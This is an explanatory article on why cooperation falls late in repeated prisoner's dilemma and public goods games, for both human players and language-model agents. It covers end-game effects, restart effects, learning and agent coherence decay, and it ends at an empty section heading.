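# Late drops in cooperation in repeated games: end-game play, restarts, learning, or a deteriorating agent

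## What is a repeated cooperation game, and why is a late drop hard to read?

A repeated cooperation game is an experiment in which two or more players repeatedly choose between an act that helps the whole group and an act that benefits only the player who takes it. Economists and psychologists use these games to study when people work together without a contract or an authority to make them. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) traces the experiments back to 1950, when Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood had two economists play the best-known of these games, the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation often falls during such a game, and it tends to fall most near the end. Researchers now have language models (the programs behind chatbots) play the same games, and the models' cooperation can fall late too. This late drop may need a different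 explanation, because a model's cooperation can fall for reasons unrelated to the end of the game.

A round is one set of simultaneous choices. A game is a series of rounds with the same partner or group, and a session is a series of games.

### One round of each game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the payoffs that many language-model studies use, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. A player therefore earns more by defecting, whether the partner cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). But if both defect, they earn 2 points in total instead of the 6 they would have earned by cooperating.

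Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) give the general definition of a prisoner's dilemma in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. T is the temptation to defect alone, R is the reward for joint cooperation, P is the punishment for joint defection, and S is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Researchers often also require 2R > T + S, so that a pair cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. That condition holds here, since 2R is 6 and T + S is 5.

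The linear public goods game carries the same conflict over to a group. In the version that Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, ran in Zurich, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 to each of the four players, whoever contributed it. If player *i* contributes $c_i$ tokens, that player earns

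$$\pi_i = 20 - c_i + 0.4\,(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4).$$

If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 20 tokens. If all four contribute everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player keeps all 20 while the others contribute theirs, that player earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the others earn 24 each. Each contributed token returns 0.4 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the group receives 1.6 in total. Fischbacher and Gächter had 140 people play ten rounds of this game, in new groups of four each round, and average contributions fell in all six sessions.

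### A known last round, and an uncertain one

In a repeated game, unlike a single-round game, a player can respond to a partner's defection by defecting in a later round. Whether that threat deters defection depends on what the players know about when the game will end.

In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a partner who cooperates first and then copies your previous move, cooperating throughout earns 30 points. Cooperating nine times and defecting in round ten earns 27 + 5 = 32, because no round remains for the partner to retaliate. But the partner can make the same calculation. If you expect the partner to defect in round ten, waiting until then to defect earns 27 + 1 = 28, while defecting in round nine earns 24 + 5 + 1 = 30. The partner can expect that too, and defect in round eight.

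Backward induction, the general form of this argument, works out play from the last round to the first. Nothing follows round ten, so both players treat it as a single game and defect. In round nine, both know that round ten will bring defection whatever they do now, so cooperating gains them nothing and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on down to round one. Embrey and colleagues state that always defecting is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of plans in which each is the best response to the other from every possible point in the game onwards. Swistak (2025), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also finds a single, inefficient equilibrium when both players know the length and know that they both know it. Two players who always defect earn 10 points each over ten rounds.

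Taken strictly, this argument predicts defection from round one, so there would be no cooperation to decline later. Explaining cooperation that starts high and falls near the end requires at least one weaker assumption, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry lists several. The full argument requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, and to stay certain even after a long run of cooperation that a rational player should never have started. But as the entry describes, David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a player thinks the other might simply copy previous moves, there are equilibria in which both cooperate for most of the game and defect only near the end.

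Experimenters can also remove the known last round. They announce a continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the present one, and let a random draw end the game. Call that probability δ. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever, which is the harshest retaliation available. A player who always cooperates expects

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}.$$

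A player who defects now takes 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of

$$5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Dal Bó and Fréchette write the same threshold as g/(1 + g), where g is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, divided by R − P. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, g equals 1.

Cooperation can hold above the threshold, but people do not always cooperate there. In the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, players in their seventh game cooperated in round one 49 per cent of the time when the payoffs and δ could sustain cooperation, and 14 per cent when they could not. One reason players defect above the threshold is that they cannot be sure their partner will start by cooperating. If a player thinks the partner is equally likely to be a permanent retaliator or someone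 who always defects, the δ needed to make cooperating worthwhile rises to 0.6 with these payoffs.

Because δ stays constant, a player in round 30 faces the same prospects as a player in round 3, and so has no reason to cooperate less as the game goes on. This reasoning fails if the experimenter also announces a maximum length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Gregory Kavka with the observation that any upper bound known to both players lets backward induction start. The reasoning may also fail if the player gets the odds wrong. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), a Gemini model's explanation combines a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round with an expected length of four rounds, but such a game would last one and a third rounds on average.

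Human players show three relevant patterns. Cooperation falls as a known last round approaches, which is the end-game effect. It jumps back up when the experimenter unexpectedly announces a new series of rounds. Andreoni (1988) tested this restart effect in *Why Free Ride?*, and fixed groups returned almost exactly to their first-round level of giving. Play also changes with experience. Embrey and colleagues found that once players have learned to cooperate up to some round and then defect, the first defection moves earlier from game to game, which is known as unravelling.

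### How a language model plays

A person remembers earlier rounds of the game, but a language-model agent usually has only the text that the experimenter's program sends it.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models with a typical setup. Each prompt contains the rules (including the payoffs and the total number of rounds), a record of both players' choices in every past round, and a request for a choice in the current round. Two neutral letters stand for cooperation and defection so that the wording doesn't bias the model. After the model answers, the program scores the round using both players' choices, adds it to the record, and sends the whole text again. In round seven, the prompt shows six past rounds and a total of ten, so the model can work out how many remain.

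The model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to a text) stay the same throughout. So if an agent cooperates in round two and defects in round nine, the difference must come from a change in the text or from randomness in the model's output. Tiredness and boredom can't explain it, though they might for a person. Anything like human learning has to happen through the record in the prompt.

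The experimenter chooses how to present that record. In the 100-round game of *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), each past round with a fixed partner adds a line giving the agent's choice, the opponent's choice and the payoff. Each line is about eleven words, so the record is roughly 1,100 words long by round 100. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) instead presents the past as a series of chat messages. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) varies the memory format as a separate factor, alongside the wording of the rules and the persona, in a ten-round game with the same four payoffs. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) also uses that game, with models that include GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

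As the text grows, an agent may show coherence decay, which is the loss, over a long run, of its ability to track the state of the task, its goal or the rules. This has no close counterpart in the human experiments. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agent might mix up which letter means cooperation, respond to round four when it is in round forty, or start trying to beat the partner when the instructions were to collect points.

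These failures may well occur together. *Drift No More* (2026) separates drift from the task, drift from the assigned role and reliance on out-of-date shared information, in 200 conversations among ten agents that all ran on a small open model, Qwen3-8B. The three failures were correlated, at 0.72 to 0.78, which gives some support for treating them under one name. But the evidence comes from one small model, and another language model was the main judge of what counted as drift.

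Decay can also be sudden. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes results from Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens (word fragments) of text. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model broke down in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear link to how close the model was to filling its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. An average over many such runs could still decline smoothly, because different runs break down at different points. The history of a ten-round game fits on half a page, so decay seems a much less likely explanation for a late drop there than in a run of millions of words.

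### Four counts that move together

Suppose every game lasts ten rounds and an experimenter plots cooperation against the round number. Each round adds one to the rounds played, leaves one fewer to play, and makes the prompt one entry longer. The number of defections on record can also rise but never fall. Any of these four changes could cause a late drop in cooperation, and the experimenter cannot separate their effects using the round number alone.

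Andreoni faced an early version of this difficulty with human players. Contributions to a public good fell with repetition. The fall could have come from people learning that they earn more by keeping their tokens, or from strategy, since repetition also lets players signal to one another and plan over several rounds. The problem also arises outside games. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), most benchmarks of long tasks report success at one fixed length and don't measure how performance changes with length. Experiments that vary how a game ends may also vary something else. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* compares games of exactly 50 rounds with games that have a 0.05 chance of ending after each round. The latter last 20 rounds on average, so the two conditions differ in length as well as in how they end.

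The made-up figures in this table show how serious this problem can be. They describe a very large number of ten-round games between a language-model agent and a simple program that defects at random in 15 per cent of rounds and otherwise cooperates.

| Round (invented data) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds still to come | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
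| Past rounds in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Partner's defections on record (average) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| Agents cooperating (%) | 100 | 100 | 98 | 94 | 89 | 84 | 78 | 72 | 66 | 60 |

Agents would produce the bottom row if they ignored their partner's lapses and switched to defection because few rounds remained. Two per cent would switch in round three, another 4 per cent in round four, 5 per cent in each of the next two rounds and 6 per cent in each of the last four.

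History-driven retaliation, in which agents react to recorded defections without regard to when the game ends, would also produce the drop. If every agent forgives one defection and defects permanently after the second, 60 per cent of agents cooperate in round ten, because the program has a 40 per cent chance of defecting at least twice in the first nine rounds. The same calculation gives every other entry in the row.

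The agents could also be losing track of which letter stands for which action. An agent that has lost track chooses at random and cooperates half the time. If 4 per cent of agents have lost track by round three and 80 per cent by round ten, with suitable numbers in between, the average curve would match the other two cases to the percentage point, although individual games would look different in all three.

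Published curves have the same problem. Affonso reports that across several cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 99 to 100 per cent cooperation and ends at 57 per cent in round ten. He suggests that the model values cooperation for its own sake, since backward induction would predict zero. But the opponents in that part of the study were fixed programs, including some that always defect or choose at random, and Opus 4.6 cooperated only 4.5 per cent of the time after an opponent's defection. Retaliation could account for much of the fall, in which case the 57 per cent partly reflects the choice of opponents. Gemini 3 Pro's curve is easier to interpret because it stays above 54 per cent through round nine and then drops to zero in round ten, while neither the length of the prompt nor the record of defections jumps suddenly. The end of the game is the likely cause, although a learned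 habit of defecting in any last round would produce the same drop as working through the payoffs.

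## Why do people defect near a known last round?

Backward induction predicts defection from round one, yet many pairs cooperate for much of the game and stop shortly before the end. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows how a small doubt about the partner can produce this pattern, even among players who care only about their own points and calculate correctly.

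### A small doubt about the partner

A simple example shows why a small doubt can be enough. Keep the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose a player thinks the partner plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying, with probability *p*. With probability 1 − *p*, the partner always defects. There are *n* rounds left, and *n* is at least 2. The player considers two plans, which earn these totals:

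| Plan | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until the last round, but defect once the partner has defected | 3(n − 1) + 5 = 3n + 2 | 0 + (n − 1) = n − 1 |
| Defect throughout | 5 + (n − 1) = n + 4 | n |

The first plan pays at least as well when

$$p(3n+2) + (1-p)(n-1) \ge p(n+4) + (1-p)n,$$

which simplifies to

$$p \ge \frac{1}{2n-1}.$$

With ten rounds left, the threshold is 1/19, or a little over 5 per cent. A player who cooperates loses one point if the partner is a defector and gains 18 points (32 instead of 14) if the partner reciprocates. The possible gain shrinks as the end approaches, so the threshold rises to 1/9 with five rounds left and 1/3 with two. In the last round, defecting earns more whatever the player believes about the partner.

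This calculation compares two plans and does not solve for the full equilibrium. It treats the partner as a fixed program that can be identified after one round, so a player whose partner cooperates in round one can safely cooperate until the last round.

In the model of Kreps and colleagues, the doubt lasts longer because a rational partner has a reason to imitate a tit-for-tat player. If the rational partner makes a move that tit-for-tat would never make, both players know that this partner is rational, and by backward induction they defect in every remaining round. The partner gains one good payoff but loses all the later cooperation. With many rounds left, the loss outweighs the gain, so the rational partner behaves exactly as a tit-for-tat player would. The other player does best to cooperate in return, whether or not the partner really is a tit-for-tat player. Near the end, there is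 little future cooperation left to protect, and defection can begin.

The model therefore limits the number of rounds with defection, regardless of the length of the game. With the payoffs above, and excluding equilibria that both players could improve on, all defection falls within the last 3 + 6/*q* rounds, where *q* is the initial probability of a tit-for-tat partner. If *q* is 0.1, that means the last 63 rounds, whether the game lasts 100 rounds or 10,000.

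For a ten-round game, though, this limit rules out almost nothing. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are loose. In their example, where the partner is certain to play tit-for-tat, the limit allows defection in any of the last ten rounds, although it should occur only in the last one. They also describe play near the end as very complex and do not solve it. So the model makes a late drop in cooperation reasonable for self-interested players, but does not determine the round in which it starts.

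The result also depends on what the players are unsure about. Kreps and colleagues found that if the doubt is about whether a partner enjoys mutual cooperation, each player must have that doubt about the other. Even then, early cooperation is only one possible equilibrium, because each player must also expect the other to cooperate. The conditions are much weaker if the doubt is about whether a partner plays tit-for-tat. Both players may cooperate even when one knows that the partner isn't a tit-for-tat player, as long as the partner is unsure that the player knows. The partner keeps acting like a tit-for-tat player and the player goes along with it, since both earn more that way.

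Doubt about the length of the game can have a similar effect. Neyman (1999) proved in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002) point out in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games* that his construction requires some chance, however small, that the game goes on for an arbitrarily long time.

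In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), James Andreoni and John Miller tested the reputation account on people by controlling whether players could build a reputation and manipulating their beliefs that the opponent might be irrational or altruistic. The players' responses strongly supported the account's prediction. This is good evidence that reputation matters, but an experimenter has to vary the end of the game to show that it causes the late drop.

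### Experiments that move the end

Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared prisoner's dilemmas of known length with ones whose length depended on die rolls. The 390 players were UCLA undergraduates, and nobody met the same partner in two games. In half of the sessions, a game lasted exactly one, two or four rounds. In the other half, a four-sided die decided whether the game continued after each round, with probability 0, 1/2 or 3/4. These probabilities give the same three lengths on average, so players under both rules expected equally long games when they made their first choice.

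Excluding the first three games of each treatment, when most of the learning took place, cooperation in the four-round games fell from 35 per cent in round one to 22, 19 and finally 11 per cent, close to the 10 per cent that Dal Bó found in single-round games. When each round had a 3/4 chance of being followed by another, 46 per cent of players cooperated in round one and 35 per cent in round four. Over all rounds, cooperation averaged about 38 per cent when the end was random and 21 per cent when it was known.

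In his data, 7 per cent of players cooperated in round two when it was the last round, and 22 per cent when two more rounds were to follow. But cooperation was also lower in the first round of the two-round games, at 13 per cent against 35 per cent in the four-round games, so the known end reduced cooperation from the start as well as at the finish.

Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, used much longer games and had each of their 80 students play only one. Every pair played at least 22 rounds, and the four groups of ten pairs differed in what they knew about round 22. The last column of this table is calculated from the two rates Normann and Wallace report.

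| What the players knew | Cooperation, rounds 1–22 (%) | Rounds 1–19 (%) | Rounds 20–22 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 22 is the last | 41.8 | 44.2 | 27 |
| At least 22 rounds, no other information | 51.1 | 48.7 | 67 |
| After round 22, a 1/6 chance of each further round | 60.0 | 61.8 | 48 |
| After round 22, a 5/6 chance of each further round | 61.3 | 62.4 | 55 |

Only the players with a known end cooperated significantly less in rounds 20, 21 and 22 than they had before. Overall cooperation did not differ significantly between groups, but this is weak evidence of no difference because pairs varied enormously. Among the ten pairs with a known end, one pair cooperated in all 44 of its choices and another in just one. With so few pairs, a real difference of 20 percentage points could easily go undetected.

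The clearest test comes from a public goods game in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* (Anderson, Hicks and Turscak, 2024), which put 180 students into fixed groups of four. In each round, every student received five tokens, worth a dollar each if kept. A contributed token paid 50 cents to each of the four members. One third of the groups knew they would play six rounds, and another third knew they would play eleven. For the rest, a die roll decided whether there would be another round, with a 5/6 chance of continuing, which gives six rounds on average. The table shows the average contribution in tokens.

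| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known end after round 6 | 2.67 | 2.83 | 2.42 | 2.63 | 1.95 | 1.08 | | | | | |
| Known end after round 11 | 2.53 | 2.50 | 2.45 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 2.07 | 2.03 | 1.65 | 1.42 | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Random end | 2.60 | 2.96 | 2.92 | 2.73 | 1.83 | 2.20 | 2.40 | 2.35 | 2.44 | 2.69 | 2.67 |
| Groups left under the random end | 15 | 14 | 13 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

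In round six, students in their last round gave 1.08 tokens, while those with five rounds to go gave 2.07. The number of rounds played cannot explain this difference, because all the students had played the same number. By round eleven, the second group's contributions had fallen to 0.48 tokens, while the few groups still playing under the random rule gave 2.67. A die determined how long those groups played, and Anderson and colleagues found no overall sign that they had been more generous to begin with. Over all rounds, contributions averaged 2.72 tokens under the random rule and 2.07 in the two known-end conditions together.

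A group's contributions might still fall because its members react to one another. Anderson and colleagues checked this by estimating how closely each student's contribution followed the student's own and the group's contributions in the previous round. After controlling for both, they found that students in the eleven-round game still gave 0.59 tokens less in round eight than in round two, and 1.27 less in round eleven. Reactions to the previous round explain only part of the fall. A slower reaction to several disappointing rounds combined might explain some of the rest.

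Anderson and colleagues summarise two earlier public goods experiments with similar findings about the late rounds. Tan and Wei compared ten-round games with games that had a 90 per cent chance of continuing, and found a steep late drop only in the fixed-length games. Lugovskyy and colleagues compared five-round games with games that had an 80 per cent chance of continuing. Neither team found a significant difference in contributions over all rounds, but an average over the whole game can hide an effect confined to the last few rounds.

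Together, these experiments show how to recognise the end-game effect. Cooperation drops in the rounds before the announced end, and the drop moves when the experimenter moves the end. It shrinks or disappears when a random draw ends the game.

This signature identifies the approaching end as a cause, but it doesn't show why the players defected. Reuben and Suetens, in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, describe two players whose choices would look the same near a known end. One cooperates only for the payoff in future rounds, and stops when there are none. The other is a conditional cooperator, who cooperates to the extent that they expect others to, and stops because they expect the others to stop.

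### Where the pattern is less tidy

Cooperation can also fall when the chance of another round stays constant. In Dal Bó's games with a 3/4 chance of another round, it declined from 46 per cent in round one to 25 per cent in round seven, before settling between 26 and 32 per cent. Players may have stopped cooperating because others had defected against them. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) ruled out this explanation in *Facing the Grim Truth* by pairing people with robots that cooperated until the person defected and then defected for ever. The players knew how the robots would behave and had no defection to retaliate against until they defected themselves, yet cooperation still fell as the rounds went on. Duffy and colleagues suggest that some players were "sniping", or defecting in the round they guessed would be the last.

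Something similar may explain the dip to 1.83 tokens in round five of the random public goods game. Anderson and colleagues suggest that students expected about six rounds, defected just before then, and went back to contributing when the game continued. Only six groups were left in round five, so the dip could be chance. But if people do guess when a game will end, a random ending weakens the end-game effect without removing it, and the effect could still contribute to a late fall in cooperation.

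The drop doesn't depend only on how many rounds remain. With two rounds left, students in the six-round public goods game gave 2.63 tokens, while those in the eleven-round game gave 1.42. Students in the longer game had had more time to disappoint one another or to learn that keeping tokens earns more, and either could have added to the drop.

Results also differ on whether a known end affects the early rounds. Dal Bó found less cooperation from round one, whereas Normann and Wallace found no clear difference before the final drop. Practice may explain this. In the first three games of each treatment, Dal Bó's players cooperated about as much with four fixed rounds (31 per cent) as with a 3/4 chance of continuing (32 per cent), and a difference appeared only in later games. Normann and Wallace's students played a single game. People seem to need no practice to defect close to a known end,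 but may need some before the end affects their first choice. Lugovskyy and colleagues' public goods experiments complicate this explanation, because their players played 15 games and still showed no difference in the early rounds.

Normann and Wallace's two random endings also produced almost identical cooperation, although they should have differed. With their payoffs, cooperation can be sustained only if the chance of another round is at least 4/13, or about 0.31. One ending had a chance of 5/6, well above this threshold, and the other had 1/6, well below it. A 1/6 chance of continuing is close to a known last round, yet cooperation in that group fell less over the last three rounds than it did among players who knew when the game would end, and the decline was not statistically significant.

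In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2011) let players switch between cooperating and defecting at almost any moment of a game that lasted 60 or 20 seconds, either exactly or on average. Average cooperation was about as high with a known end as with a random one in the 60-second games, and higher with a known end in the 20-second games. Players with a known end cooperated more at the start and less at the finish, so there was still a late drop. As they gained experience, they defected closer to the end, whereas in games with separate rounds, experience usually strengthens the end-game effect. One explanation Bigoni and colleagues discuss is that a player who can react at once loses very little by waiting too long to defect, and may gain a lot from the extra cooperation.

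Some people cooperate even in a round they know is the last. In Dal Bó's four-round games 11 per cent did so, and one of Normann and Wallace's pairs cooperated through round 22. A concern for reputation cannot explain a last-round choice. Milchtaich and Weiss offer a model in which a history of cooperation changes what players want, for instance because betraying a partner feels more wrong after each round of cooperation. Such players could cooperate to the end. The model may describe Normann and Wallace's pair, but on its own it predicts the opposite of a late drop, so it can apply to only some of the players in these experiments.

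## Why does human cooperation jump back after a surprise restart?

If people cooperate less because few rounds remain, unexpectedly adding rounds should bring cooperation back. Andreoni added rounds to test a different explanation, that people give less because they gradually learn they earn more by keeping their tokens. Someone who has learned this should still keep their tokens, however many rounds the experimenter adds.

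### The first surprise restart

Andreoni had 70 economics students at the University of Michigan play a public goods game in groups of five. In each of ten rounds, every student received 50 tokens. Students earned one cent for each token they kept, while each token they contributed paid half a cent to each of the five group members. After each round, students learned only their group's total contribution and their own earnings.

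He ran the experiment twice, with 35 students each time. Fifteen were "partners", in three groups that stayed the same throughout. The other 20 were "strangers", whom a computer reshuffled into new groups of five after every round. All the students knew that they would play ten rounds and whether their group would change.

A partner who gave generously in round two might encourage the same four people to give in round three. A stranger could expect almost no such return. So if strategy was keeping contributions up, partners should have given more than strangers, and the gap should have closed by round ten, when neither had a future to protect. The average contributions, in tokens, showed the reverse:

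| Round | Partners | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.1 | 25.4 |
| 2 | 22.9 | 26.6 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 24.3 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 22.2 |
| 5 | 18.4 | 23.1 |
| 6 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| 7 | 12.8 | 17.8 |
| 8 | 11.2 | 19.7 |
| 9 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 12.2 |

In round ten, 70 per cent of partners gave nothing, compared with 42.5 per cent of strangers. Partners and strangers had the same amount of practice, so learning doesn't easily explain the difference.

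Only the students in the second run, 15 partners and 20 strangers, experienced a restart. After round ten, Andreoni told them that they had finished early and had just enough time for ten more rounds under the same rules. Partners stayed in their groups, and the computer kept reshuffling the strangers. He stopped after three more rounds because he had a limited budget for paying students.

The partners' average contribution in round eleven was only 0.2 tokens below their average in round one. Six of the 15 partners gave the same amount as in round one, five gave more and four gave less. The partners' contributions in rounds twelve and thirteen were close to those in rounds two and three. The strangers' average rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, then fell to 5.3 by round thirteen.

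The announcement didn't change what a token was worth, so a partner who gave nothing in round ten because keeping tokens pays had the same reason to give nothing in round eleven. Simple learning therefore can't explain the partners' recovery. But Andreoni acknowledged that students might learn the best choice for a single round without working out the backward induction for all ten, so giving in round eleven could still make sense to them. He doubted that more practice would change the result, because Selten and Stoecker had found a similar recovery in the prisoner's dilemma. Their players met a new partner every ten rounds, and the recovery persisted after 25 games.

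### Partners and strangers in later experiments

Only three groups of partners experienced the restart, so the result needed a replication. Rachel Croson ran one in *Partners and strangers revisited* (1996), with groups of four, the same half-unit return on each contribution, and a surprise restart after ten rounds. Twenty-four people played as partners, and another 24 as strangers in two sessions of 12. This time the partners gave significantly more than the strangers over the first ten rounds. Croson concluded that her results, unlike Andreoni's, were compatible with strategic play, but agreed that simple learning could not explain them.

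In *Partners versus Strangers*, Andreoni and Croson (2008) later tallied 13 comparisons, including their own two. Strangers gave more in four, partners gave more in five, and four showed no difference. The results may be mixed partly because strangers' choices vary more, as Croson and Palfrey and Prisbrey both found, and in small samples this extra variation could push the comparison either way. Andreoni's original test also probably overstated the certainty of the ranking, because it treated all 700 choices as independent even though players in the same group influence one another.

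In both restart experiments, contributions recovered far more among partners than among strangers. Staying in a fixed group therefore seems to strengthen the restart effect, even though it has no consistent effect on average giving. That fits strategic play, but Andreoni and Croson doubt that reputation explains much of the difference between partners and strangers. Other experiments suggest that people learn the benefits of building a reputation only after playing many finite games, and most players in public goods experiments have played just one.

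### Giving as an investment

Ambrus and Pathak (2006), in *Cooperation over finite horizons*, offer a strategic explanation that doesn't require players to hide what they are like. Their model has selfish players, who care only about their own earnings, and reciprocal players, who give more when others give or when they expect others to. Everyone knows how many of each are in the group. A selfish player can profit from giving early because it leads reciprocal players to give more later. With fewer rounds left, selfish players gain less from giving, so they cut back, and reciprocal players follow. An unexpected new series adds rounds, which makes giving profitable for selfish players again.

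With Andreoni's payoffs, contributing a token costs a player half a cent, and each token the others give in response earns the player half a cent. By this rough calculation, a selfish player profits if contributing one token leads the other four to give more than one extra token in total over the remaining rounds.

In Ambrus and Pathak's experiments, when the average contribution of a player's groupmates was one unit higher in the first round of a restarted game, the player gave 0.73 units more in the second. Suppose all four groupmates respond this way in every round. One extra token raises the average that each of them sees by a quarter of a token, so together they give

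$$4 \times 0.73 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.73$$

tokens more in the next round. They then respond to one another's increases. Each sees three groupmates giving extra and the selfish player giving nothing extra, so the round after that brings

$$0.73 \times 0.73 \times \tfrac{3}{4} \approx 0.40$$

more. With one round left for the others to respond, the token loses money. With two rounds left, it brings in 1.13 tokens and makes a small profit. On these assumptions, a selfish player would give up to round eight, keep everything in rounds nine and ten, and start giving again if the experimenter announced ten more rounds.

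Ambrus and Pathak tested the model with a series of ten-round games. After each game, the group had a 25 per cent chance of staying together for another ten rounds; otherwise, the players moved to new groups. Before a restarted game, 69 per cent of players predicted that nobody would contribute in its last round. All of these players still contributed in the first round, giving more than half their tokens on average. They remembered how the previous game had ended and expected the next one to end the same way.

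Ambrus and Pathak also found more direct support for the model. They used separate gift-giving games to classify players as selfish or reciprocal. The average selfish player stopped contributing between rounds five and six, and the average reciprocal player between rounds seven and eight. The model predicts this order because selfish players stop when giving no longer pays, while reciprocal players keep responding to what others have given. However, these restarts were less of a surprise than Andreoni's, because everyone knew that the group might stay together.

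In Andreoni's experiment, the strangers' average contribution rose briefly by 4.6 tokens after the restart, even though a gift had almost no chance of benefiting them in a later round. Unless the rise was chance, something other than investment must have caused it.

### A fresh start

A restart may also make players more hopeful about how much others will contribute. Many players are conditional cooperators, who give more when they expect others to, so this hope could raise their contributions. Chaudhuri (2018), in *Belief Heterogeneity and the Restart Effect in a Public Goods Game*, measured these expectations among 188 students in Auckland. They played in groups of four for ten rounds, then for two more series of five rounds. In some sessions, he paid students to predict their groupmates' average contribution before rounds 1, 10, 11 and 16. The table gives average contributions as a percentage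 of the tokens each student received.

| Condition | Round 10 | Round 11 (first restart) | Round 15 | Round 16 (second restart) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners, no predictions | 22.3 | 67.7 | 53.2 | 72.7 |
| Partners, with predictions | 25.2 | 38.6 | 20.2 | 31.1 |
| Strangers, no predictions | 27.8 | 30.3 | 22.2 | 27.8 |
| Strangers, with predictions | 25.9 | 30.7 | 23.2 | 30.2 |

Partners gave significantly more after both restarts, and strangers did not. Partners' expectations also partly recovered. They expected their groupmates to give 51.2 per cent of their tokens before round one, 33.9 per cent before round ten and 42.7 per cent before round eleven. Strangers' expectations rose only from 37.7 to 38.2 per cent at the restart.

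Expectations and contributions rose together, but this does not show that higher expectations caused the higher contributions. A player who contributes as an investment should also expect others to contribute more at the start of a new series, because they now have the same reason to invest. Among partners who made predictions, expectations rose by 8.8 percentage points and contributions by 13.4, so expectations explain the whole rise only if each extra point of expectation raised contributions by more than a point. The largest jump in contributions, from 22.3 to 67.7 per cent, was among students who made no predictions, so their expectations are unknown. Chaudhuri attributes the recovery mainly to students who started out optimistic, but he found no significant differences in how much optimists, moderates and pessimists changed.

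His partners also moved to new groups at each restart and stayed in them until the next. Their contributions recovered even though they no longer faced the people who had let them down, or whom they had let down. With this design, we can't separate the effect of the new groupmates from the effect of starting a new series. Andreoni's partners, by contrast, recovered with the same groupmates.

Andreoni also suggested that partners may be trying to establish a norm, or shared standard of giving, and that the decline shows they are failing. At a restart, they might try again and aim for the highest level they reached before, which was usually near round one. Strangers have less reason to try because they have less power to enforce a norm.

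A new beginning might also restore people's motivation, even if their expectations stay the same. Brandts, Rott and Solà (2015), in *Not just like starting over*, note that dates such as the start of a week or a season can feel like a fresh start. The best evidence for this explanation comes from outside the laboratory. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 1,589 borrowing groups in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Each group, usually five people, owed a loan jointly, and every member lost access to future credit if the group did not repay in full. Each member could gain by paying less than a fair share and leaving the others to make up the difference.

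Among groups that went on to another loan, the share of the scheduled payment they made fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month. When a new loan began, it rose by 4.24 points, although most groups had the same members and faced the same incentives. The decline was faster after each new loan. Borrowers described members who had become "lethargic" or "tired of paying". Sabin and colleagues argue that motivation wears off and that a new loan revives it. They reject an end-game explanation because the lender set no limit on the number of loans, and because a member who planned to cheat would have done better to stop paying at once than to pay for months and then let the group lose its credit.

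At these restarts, borrowers received new money as well as an announcement, and the lender's staff reminded them of their duties to one another. Sabin and colleagues partly addressed the effect of the money by also measuring how promptly a group made any payment, however small, and this measure rose at restarts too. But the reminder came with every new loan, so the data don't separate its effect from the effect of starting again.

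### Self-interest and confusion

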